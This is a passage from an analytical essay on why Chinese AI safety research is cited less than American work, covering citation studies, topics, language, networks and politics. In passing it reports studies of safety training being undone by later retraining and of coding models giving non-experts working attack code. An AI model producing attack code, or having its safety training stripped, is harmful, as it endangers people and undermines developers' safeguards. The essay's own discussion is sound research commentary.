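Differences in subfield do not seem to explain the discount. Chinese chemistry papers could be cited less because they are in subfields that interest Americans less, and papers did receive more American citations when Americans were active in the subfield, but controlling for this did not reduce the discount. It was about 25% with only basic controls and 28% with subfield, distance, personal ties and other factors added. The discount also showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018, although it should have shrunk if Americans were simply slow to notice a newcomer.

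The researchers repeated the comparison for the other leading chemistry countries and found no significant discount for any of them. American researchers cited Swiss papers 74% more than matched papers from elsewhere and German papers 59% more. These premiums are larger than China's discount, and the papers matched with Chinese ones presumably included Swiss and German papers. Part of the Chinese discount may therefore come from Americans citing Swiss and German chemistry unusually often.

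Prejudice against Chinese people does not seem to explain the gap. The sample included 40 scientists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China, 29 of them in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. Their papers received slightly more American citations than similar papers, although the estimate is imprecise with so few scientists. The gap was hardly larger in subfields with retracted papers, which is evidence against another possible cause, distrust of Chinese research after several misconduct scandals.

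American inventors also cited Chinese chemistry papers less, an average of 0.083 times per paper in their patents, compared with 0.255 for papers from other foreign countries. The shortfall was 25% after adjusting for year and journal, and between 30% and 42% in the matched samples. Qiu and colleagues see this as the same neglect in industry. A supporter of the quality argument could reply that companies have money at stake and little reason to overlook a useful paper. The patent results are also weaker evidence, because the researchers had no list of patents that could have cited each paper.

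The estimates imply a discount of roughly a third for Chinese scientists who had not trained in the United States and an eighth for those who had, though this difference is only weakly significant. American researchers with Chinese names showed no clear discount against Chinese papers. Chinese scientists who published in their own specialism also faced a smaller discount, but only the most specialised 1% faced none. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a lack of awareness best explains the discount, because elite scientists in China have less access to the networks through which Americans hear about new work.

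### What matching cannot remove

Citations are a noisy measure of quality, so papers matched on citations can still differ in quality. Suppose the typical Chinese paper deserves 10 citations and the typical non-Chinese paper deserves 20, and that half of the variation within each group is luck. A researcher matches a Chinese paper with 20 citations to a non-Chinese one with 20. The non-Chinese paper is typical of its group, so it probably deserved its 20. The Chinese paper has 10 more than is typical for its group, and about half of those were probably luck, so it deserved about 15. If American readers could see the difference, they would cite the Chinese paper 25% less without being biased or uninformed. Matching on journal as well and restricting the sample to elite scientists reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

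The estimate could also be too low. If Europeans and Japanese also overlook Chinese work, a Chinese paper had to be better than a German one to get the same number of citations from them. The matched Chinese papers would then be stronger, and the true American discount would be more than 28%. Qiu and colleagues also tried other ways of accounting for quality. Their results held when they ignored domestic citations, counted them in full, removed citations that probably came from Chinese scientists living abroad, or did not match on citations at all.

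American training is also ambiguous evidence. Earlier research found that Chinese chemistry students in the United States performed about as well as winners of a prestigious American fellowship. Chinese scientists with American training may therefore receive more citations because they are better chemists, not only because they know more Americans.

Paper quality less easily explains why American researchers with Chinese names treated Chinese papers differently than other Americans did. If the papers were worse, both groups should have cited them less. The researchers with Chinese names might have favoured friends or former colleagues, but then personal ties would still be affecting who cites whom.

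### From chemistry to AI safety

The 28% discount is close to ETO's 26% gap between the average citations of Chinese and American safety papers, but the two figures measure different things. ETO counted citations from all countries, while the chemistry study counted only American citations and compared Chinese papers with those from other countries outside the United States.

A discount of this size could not explain the whole gap in foreign citations of safety papers. The rough estimate based on NISTEP's shares was 13 foreign citations for the average Chinese safety paper and 37 for the average American one. If every foreign researcher discounted Chinese work by 28%, removing that discount would raise the Chinese figure only to about 19.

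Qiu and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields with different kinds of teams, different patterns of migration or more tightly clustered research. AI safety differs from chemistry in ways that could make the discount larger or smaller. Safety researchers post much of their work online as free preprints, which should make foreign papers easier to find. But Chinese chemists lead many parts of their field, while in safety Americans publish more and coined much of the vocabulary. American safety researchers can therefore rely on domestic work more easily than American chemists can. The chemistry sample also ends in 2018 and contains only elite scientists, whereas many Chinese groups now publishing on safety are new.

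### How topics affect average citations

A country's average citations per paper can be low because its researchers choose topics with fewer readers. In the invented example below, papers on chatbot safety have 40 citations each and papers on image classifiers have 20, whichever country they come from.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on chatbot safety (40 citations each) | 70 | 30 |
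| Papers on image classifiers (20 citations each) | 30 | 70 |
| Average citations per paper | 34 | 26 |

B's average is 24% lower, although readers treat the two countries' papers on each topic exactly alike. With two topics, the gap due to the choice of topic is:

$$\text{gap}=(\text{difference in topic share})\times(\text{difference in citations per paper})$$

In the example this is 0.4 × 20, or 8 citations.

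Chinese and American AI researchers favour different topics. CSET grouped AI papers into clusters on related subjects and looked at where each country's highly cited and top-conference papers were concentrated. China had a disproportionate share in clusters on general computer vision and on the use of AI in surveillance and industry. The United States had a disproportionate share in clusters on new deep learning methods, such as transformers (the design behind most chatbots), and on AI ethics and safety. ETO's *The state of global AI research* describes a similar division for 2017 to 2022, with Chinese researchers focusing more on robotics and especially vision.

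The Research Almanac's figures for 2019 to 2024 can be used to test whether China's emphasis on vision lowers its average. The table's shares and its averages for other AI papers are calculated from ETO's counts, assuming that ETO also classes all vision and safety papers as AI.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Vision papers as a share of AI papers | 24% | 44% |
| Safety papers as a share of AI papers | 4.5% | 1.5% |
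| Average citations, all AI papers | 33.9 | 22.3 |
| Average citations, vision papers | 45.6 | 25.2 |
| Average citations, other AI papers | 30.2 | 20.0 |
| Average citations, safety papers | 48.1 | 35.5 |

Vision papers have more citations on average than other AI papers in both China and the United States, so China's emphasis on them slightly raises its average. If 24% of Chinese AI papers were about vision, as in the United States, and each kind of paper kept its current average, the Chinese average would fall from 22.3 to 21.3 citations per paper. ETO's figures also show a wider gap between the two countries in vision than in AI as a whole.

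The American interest in safety has the opposite effect, but a small one. In its edition covering 2018 to 2023, ETO found that safety papers averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI papers. But they are such a small part of AI research that the American average would fall by only about half a citation if Americans wrote as few of them as Chinese researchers do.

This calculation uses very broad topics. Vision, for example, includes both medical imaging and pedestrian tracking, and the two countries may specialise in different parts of it. Using narrower topics could show a larger effect.

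### Topics within AI safety

Differences in topic within safety could still explain a substantial part of the citation gap between Chinese and American safety papers, alongside the younger age of the Chinese papers. The two averages differ by 12.6 citations. If one type of safety paper made up 20 percentage points more of the Chinese total than of the American one, those papers would have to average 63 fewer citations than the others to produce the whole gap, which is more than the average safety paper from either country has. A more plausible difference of 20 citations would produce a gap of 4, or about a third of the total.

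Chinese researchers seem to concentrate on attacks and defences. ETO counts 8,984 Chinese papers on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024, compared with 6,064 American ones. The Chinese papers average 25.9 citations, well below the 35.5 for Chinese safety papers as a whole. Yearly output roughly doubled in China over the period and fell by 9% in the United States. However, many of the Chinese papers are evidently not about safety, since ETO counts more of them in this category than in its whole safety category.

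Concordia AI found that Chinese safety papers on the most advanced models, up to the end of 2024, were mostly about alignment and robustness. Few were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, although its share was growing. Western interpretability researchers would have had relatively little Chinese work to cite.

The two countries' interests overlap more in research on language models. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort papers from 77 leading computer science conferences into 50 topics. Adapting models efficiently, improving their reasoning and reducing false statements were prominent in both countries. Chinese researchers paid more attention to models that combine images and text, and American researchers to applications and prompting methods. If safety research on language models follows the same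 pattern, differences in topic should explain less of the gap for newer papers.

Rungta and colleagues compared language processing papers and found that Chinese papers had fewer citations than American ones even within the same subfield, which is also evidence that topic is not the only cause. However, adjusting for topic removes some real differences in quality, because choosing a problem that matters to other researchers is part of doing good research.

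### Signs of quality in safety research

Awards and conference decisions are evidence of quality that doesn't depend on citations. The best example in safety comes from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why safety training can be undone so easily. Developers first train a language model on a huge quantity of text, then train it further to behave well. The researchers found that later training tends to move the model back towards its original behaviour, which they call elasticity.

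They explained this with compression theory, which treats a language model as a way of storing text efficiently. Their analysis implies that, because safety training uses far less data than the original training, later training can weaken the effects of safety training much more than those of the original training, possibly by orders of magnitude. In experiments, the effects of safety training disappeared quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its original behaviour. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in those trained on more text. This is a problem for any developer, in China or elsewhere, whose customers can retrain its models.

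The paper won a Best Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading international conference on language processing, according to the ACL Anthology. All ten researchers worked at Peking University, and two of them also worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The award is good evidence that a Chinese group can produce safety research of the highest standard, but it isn't evidence of how good the average Chinese safety paper is.

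Conference acceptances cover many more papers. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. These figures are for all AI research, of which safety was a very small part.

Deng and colleagues tried to measure originality across all the sciences by checking whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the older work it builds on. For a paper $p$ and one of its references $r$, they calculate:

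$$d=\frac{n_p-n_{pr}}{n_p+n_{pr}+n_r}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of later papers that cite only $p$, $n_r$ the number that cite only $r$, and $n_{pr}$ the number that cite both. If 100 later papers cite only the new paper $p$, 20 cite both and 80 cite only the old paper $r$, the score is 0.4. A high average across a paper's references means the paper has largely replaced them.

Chinese papers have been catching up with Western ones on this measure since 2000. They are still behind, though improving, on a related measure of whether a paper stays important as researchers build on it. Both measures count domestic citations, so Chinese researchers' habit of citing each other could affect the scores.

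Critics often describe Chinese AI research as plentiful but unoriginal. CSET quotes several Chinese researchers who wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2021 that "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking" in their country. They were writing about AI in general. On safety, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an online post, describes Chinese discussion forums as mostly English-language, with members "just repeating/translating Western AI Safety concepts". That criticism applies to the forums, many of whose members live outside China, and not to university research. The post mentions only one group doing technical alignment work in China. Concordia AI counted 24 research groups working on frontier safety by December 2024, up from 11 in May.

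Concordia AI wrote in May 2024 that the quality and relevance of Chinese frontier safety research had risen substantially. It pointed to new work on unlearning, on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests for power-seeking in models.

Many Chinese safety papers start from Western ideas and can still be useful to Western researchers. For example, IBM and ServiceNow test their products on BeaverTails, which includes some questions that came from Anthropic.

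## How language and personal networks affect who gets cited

Researchers can cite a paper only if they hear about it and understand it. Qiu and colleagues concluded that American chemists under-cite Chinese papers mostly because they do not know about them, and the same could be true in AI safety.

Language could reduce foreign citations in three ways. Some papers exist only in Chinese. Others are in English, but their authors struggled to write or present them. Even when a paper is in good English, much of the discussion around it may be in Chinese.

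### Papers that exist only in Chinese

Western authors have practical reasons to avoid Chinese-language sources. According to *Citation of non-English peer review publications*, many cannot read or obtain them, and they may fear that their readers couldn't check the claims. Journal editors also struggle to recruit reviewers who can verify non-English references. Chinese-language sources include the first descriptions of the malaria drug artemisinin, which Chinese scientists published in Chinese journals in the 1970s.

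Articles in languages other than English get fewer citations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes two studies that found this and recommended leaving such articles out when comparing countries. Otherwise, a country whose researchers often publish in their own language looks weaker than it is. In psychiatry, *The production and recognition of psychiatric original articles published in languages other than English* (Baethge, 2013) found that early citations of these articles often came largely from the same region, and sometimes from the same journal.

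*Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers* (2021) compared 16,224 English preprints that cited at least one non-English document with 16,378 randomly chosen preprints from a similar mix of years and disciplines. The preprints with non-English references were less likely to appear later in a journal or conference (57.9%, compared with 67% of the others) and had slightly fewer citations. The study could not adjust for differences between individual authors, so the references themselves may not be the cause. Researchers who cite Russian or Chinese papers may, for example, work at less prominent institutions.

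*The citation advantage of foreign language references for Chinese social science papers* (2019) covers 950,302 papers from 1998 to 2013 and their 8.2 million references. Papers that cited foreign-language work, nearly all of it English, received significantly more citations than those that did not. The advantage remained after adjusting for discipline, collaboration, and the prestige of the journal and institution. Chinese researchers therefore seem to have more to gain from reading English than Western researchers do from reading Chinese.

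Researchers abroad cite few Chinese papers even when they are in English, which a language barrier does not explain. Papers at NeurIPS and in the ACL Anthology are mostly in English, and the Chinese ones still had fewer citations. The chemistry study used only English-language journals and found that Chinese papers received 28% fewer citations. Publishing only in Chinese reduces China's total influence abroad, but such work is largely missing from the databases behind these comparisons.

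### Writing and presenting in English

A paper in English can still be at a disadvantage if its authors grew up speaking another language. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) describes this problem in astronomy, where few researchers are trained to write papers and most leading journals accept only English. Language barriers can also discourage researchers from giving talks, asking questions or attending conferences, so people who might cite their work have fewer chances to hear about it.

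*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) suggests that AI tools help some non-native speakers write in the style that English-language journals expect, although access to good tools is uneven. The title of another study gives its main finding: *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). If awkward English were a major reason for the citation gap, the gap should be narrower for papers written since about 2023, but most of the citation studies end too early to check this. AI is also less helpful to a nervous speaker answering questions after a talk.

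Comparing China with other countries where few people speak English as a first language gives mixed results. The chemistry study found a citation discount for China but not for any other leading producer, including Japan, which publishes the third-largest number of chemistry papers. This suggests that a first language very different from English does not necessarily lower citations.

Figures for science as a whole suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues found that, of the six countries with the most research, China and Japan were the least favoured in citations, behind the United States, Britain, France and Germany. When NISTEP ranked papers by American citations alone, similar shares of Chinese, Japanese and South Korean papers reached the top group, and the British share was far higher. Language could be one reason, but East Asian researchers may also have fewer personal contacts in the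 United States. Political rivalry is less likely to explain the Japanese and South Korean figures, since both countries are American allies.

### Discussion that takes place in Chinese

Western researchers can read a Peking University paper in English without knowing how Chinese scientists discuss the same problem among themselves. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects the views of three prominent scientists, mostly from Chinese-language sources. Many of these sources are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. According to the post, people who do not read Chinese sometimes assume there is no such discussion.

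One of the three, Huang Tiejun, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He was referring to the unpredictable behavior of neural networks, which also concerns many Western safety researchers.

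Translation would not necessarily lead to more citations. The post describes some of the scientists' ideas as vague or inconsistent. For example, it criticises the 2021 article that Huang co-wrote for using "consciousness" to mean both a way of learning efficiently and a tendency to escape human control. A Western researcher who read a translation of the article might reasonably decide not to cite it.

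Concordia AI's newsletter lets English readers follow more of this discussion. *AI Safety in China #24*, from late 2025, summarises a 58-page report by a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term.

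The same issue covers an essay by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, who argues that China's central government should have the power to suspend development of extremely dangerous AI. It also describes an essay on AI and biological weapons by Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University. Both essays appeared in academic journals that few Western safety researchers are likely to follow.

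Some of the other items were already available in English, including a government white paper and the paper on PACEbench, the Chinese hacking benchmark. The newsletter mainly helps readers notice these. It summarizes the rest but leaves out the full methods, which a researcher would need before relying on CAICT's test results. Concordia also chooses what to include, and because it works to promote AI safety in China, its selection may make the subject look more prominent there than it is.

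### How researchers come across papers

There are far more safety papers than anyone can read, so researchers rely on other people to point out the useful ones. A colleague shares a link, a speaker mentions a result, or a reviewer tells an author that a relevant paper is missing. Reviewers also see new work before publication. Comparison tables are another way to find work. For example, a developer who looks up IBM's results for its guard models will find BeaverTails there.

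The number of citations a paper gets therefore depends on three things:

$$\text{citations}=\text{possible users}\times\text{share who come across it}\times\text{share of those who cite it}$$

Suppose a British paper and a Chinese paper are equally useful to the same 500 American researchers. Of these, 200 come across the British paper through colleagues and talks, and 140 come across the Chinese one the same way. If a tenth of the people who find each paper cite it, the British paper gets 20 citations and the Chinese paper gets 14, or 30% fewer, even though researchers who found either paper were equally likely to cite it.

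The citation counts in a database would be the same if 200 researchers had found each paper but fewer had thought the Chinese one worth citing. To tell whether fewer researchers had found the Chinese paper or fewer had chosen to cite it, someone would have to ask researchers which papers they had seen, or use records of who had opened them.

### Forums and company blogs

Western safety researchers post some of their results outside journals and conferences, either on company research blogs such as Anthropic's or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online forums with long discussions of AI risk. Readers can respond within hours, and a popular post may reach most of the people working on a narrow problem.

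Citation databases cover forum posts poorly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, for example, Roytburg and Miller (2025) limited their data to conference papers and acknowledge that this omits influential preprints and company reports. Yet their reference list includes an Alignment Forum post about outer and inner misalignment and the web page where Anthropic shares a preference dataset.

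Researchers who do not take part in forums such as LessWrong miss a chance to publicise their work. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, many younger Chinese researchers follow international debates on X, but the older scientists' ideas do not seem to have been debated in the way that is common on LessWrong. An American researcher who finds most new work through a forum might never see the work of a Shanghai group that posts only a preprint.

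Citation databases undercount influence in both directions. A Tsinghua paper's citation count does not rise when an engineer at an American company discusses it in a blog post, and a database may also miss an idea that a Tsinghua student takes from the Alignment Forum. Since Western researchers publish more on blogs and forums, the missing references probably hide more Western influence on China than the reverse.

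### Separate communities within safety research

Personal networks also divide researchers by subject. Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They define safety as work on problems such as robustness and control of advanced systems, while ethics includes fairness and accountability. ETO's broad definition of safety covers much of both fields.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords and checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% were within safety or within ethics.

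Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart in the co-author network than expected by chance. A safety researcher could reach an average of 16.9% of the ethics researchers within five co-author links. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

The divide may be less sharp than these numbers suggest. Half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, so it is hard to see them as members of separate communities. The 83.1% figure matches a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have left out these authors' links or assigned each author to one side. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, because 58% of the shortest paths between the fields run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated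 to the divide.

Roytburg and Miller's study suggests that some Chinese work could be neglected because it belongs to a different specialism rather than because it is Chinese, although the study measures neither citations nor nationality. An American who studies unfair hiring software may ignore a Chinese paper on attacks against image classifiers, but would probably ignore the same paper if it came from Stanford. Roytburg and Miller plan to release their data, so someone could add each author's country and check whether Chinese and American researchers are as divided as safety and ethics researchers.

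### Co-authorship between the United States and China

American safety researchers write more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, used ETO's data to show that China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

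These joint papers give some Chinese groups a direct route to American readers. A Tsinghua researcher's coauthor at Berkeley can mention the paper in talks and pass it on to students. Most Chinese papers lack this advantage. China's first place also partly reflects its size, and across AI, Chinese and American researchers write fewer joint papers than the two countries' output and other partnerships would predict.

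Bucknall and colleagues also describe an older link, Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much larger neural networks and that researchers around the world adopted. The work was not about safety, and it might have spread as far from a laboratory without foreign ties, but it shows that a very useful paper from China can reach foreign researchers.

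Security concerns make new partnerships harder. Researchers may have to check whether a foreign partner has military links or works at an institution on a sanctions list. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could reveal sensitive information, help a rival build more capable AI or let someone hide a weakness in shared software. They consider tests for knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons particularly sensitive. Cooperation may therefore be hardest on the severe risks covered by the narrow definition of AI safety.

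### What happens when scientists move

If contacts matter, scientists who move to a new country should get more citations from it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 8,179 researchers from all fields who had moved abroad once. Each had published for at least five years both before and after the move, with at least three papers in each period. The team matched each mover with one researcher who had stayed in the old country and another who had always worked in the new one. All three had started publishing in the same year and had a similar number of papers on similar topics.

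After moving, the researchers wrote far fewer papers with people in their old country and far more with people in the new one. The origins of their citations changed little. Most came from countries other than these two, both before and after the move. Slightly more came from the old country than from the new one before the move, and slightly fewer afterwards.

This seems to conflict with the chemistry study, in which Chinese scientists who had trained in the United States faced a much smaller citation discount there. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

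The studies cover different people. The researchers in Wu and colleagues' study most often left the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy. A British physicist who moves to Boston probably already knows many American physicists and has presented work to them. A Chinese chemist who spends four years in an American laboratory may gain contacts that would have been hard to make otherwise.

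Career stage also differs. Doctoral students and junior researchers meet many of the people who will later run laboratories, review papers and organise conferences. The researchers in the migration study were established when they moved, and their earlier papers already had readers.

The effect of training may also be too small to stand out in the migration study. The chemistry estimates imply that American-trained Chinese scientists get about 30% more American citations than those without such training. For a researcher with 100 citations, 15 of them from the United States, that would add only four or five. Even if that gain removed more than half of the discount, it would look minor beside a complete change of co-authors.

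The chemistry result is also only weakly significant. A migration study that covered only Chinese safety researchers and counted American citations separately would be a much stronger test of whether contacts matter in this field.

### Does China have a safety community to cite?

Sceptics on English-language forums argued in 2023 that China had hardly any AI safety community. The founder of the one group said to be doing technical alignment work was paying for it himself because he could not navigate the Western non-profit funding system. The sceptics argued that years of effort to build a field had failed mainly because too few people knew both Western safety circles and Chinese technical circles well.

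The claim about the size of the field was too pessimistic when it was made and is now badly out of date. Peking University released BeaverTails that same year, and Concordia AI counted 24 groups working on frontier safety by the end of 2024. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the country's largest and best clusters of safety research.

Other parts of the criticism are better supported. The shortage of people who know both communities is consistent with the evidence on networks, although Concordia AI now fills some of that gap. Public concern also does not always lead to research. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not become a major producer of safety work, so Western researchers would find little there to cite.

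### Political distrust

Tension between the US and Chinese governments could also make researchers less willing to cite each other. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) tested this across science and engineering in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They set the start of the tension at 2016, when American political rhetoric about China became more hostile.

They compared the references in about 2.8 million American and British papers from 2011 to 2019. On average, about 2% of the references were to Chinese work. The American share did not, on average, fall relative to the British share after 2016, as it should have done if hostility had made Americans avoid Chinese work.

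In 2.1 million papers by teams in China, citations of American work fell relative to citations of British work, especially for recent and highly cited research. Scientists in the United States with Chinese names also cited research from China less, and many reported being afraid. They may have worried that visible links with China would attract suspicion.

Rising tension therefore does not explain why Americans already cited little Chinese work before 2016. The test could miss long-standing distrust that did not change that year, and would miss a change that affected British and American researchers equally. The data end in 2019, before ChatGPT and the 2026 dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS. AI safety may also be more politically sensitive than most subjects in the study.

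Evidence of prejudice against Chinese scientists in American universities is mixed. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (Cook, 2026) compared staff in leading departments of sociology, economics, chemistry and physics. Chinese men needed more citations than other men to hold a similarly prestigious post, while Chinese women needed fewer than other women. General hostility towards Chinese scientists would not easily explain the advantage for women. The study also concerns hiring, not whose papers people cite.

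Political tension may do more harm by weakening the contacts through which researchers hear about new work. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 scientists during American investigations into links with China. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with partners in other foreign countries, and the difference was greater when the measure included citations.

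Students also link the two countries. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, which they estimate meant about 5,760 fewer Chinese students by 2019. More of these students went to other English-speaking countries. Some will now be starting their own laboratories, with more former colleagues in places such as Britain, Canada and Australia and fewer in the United States.
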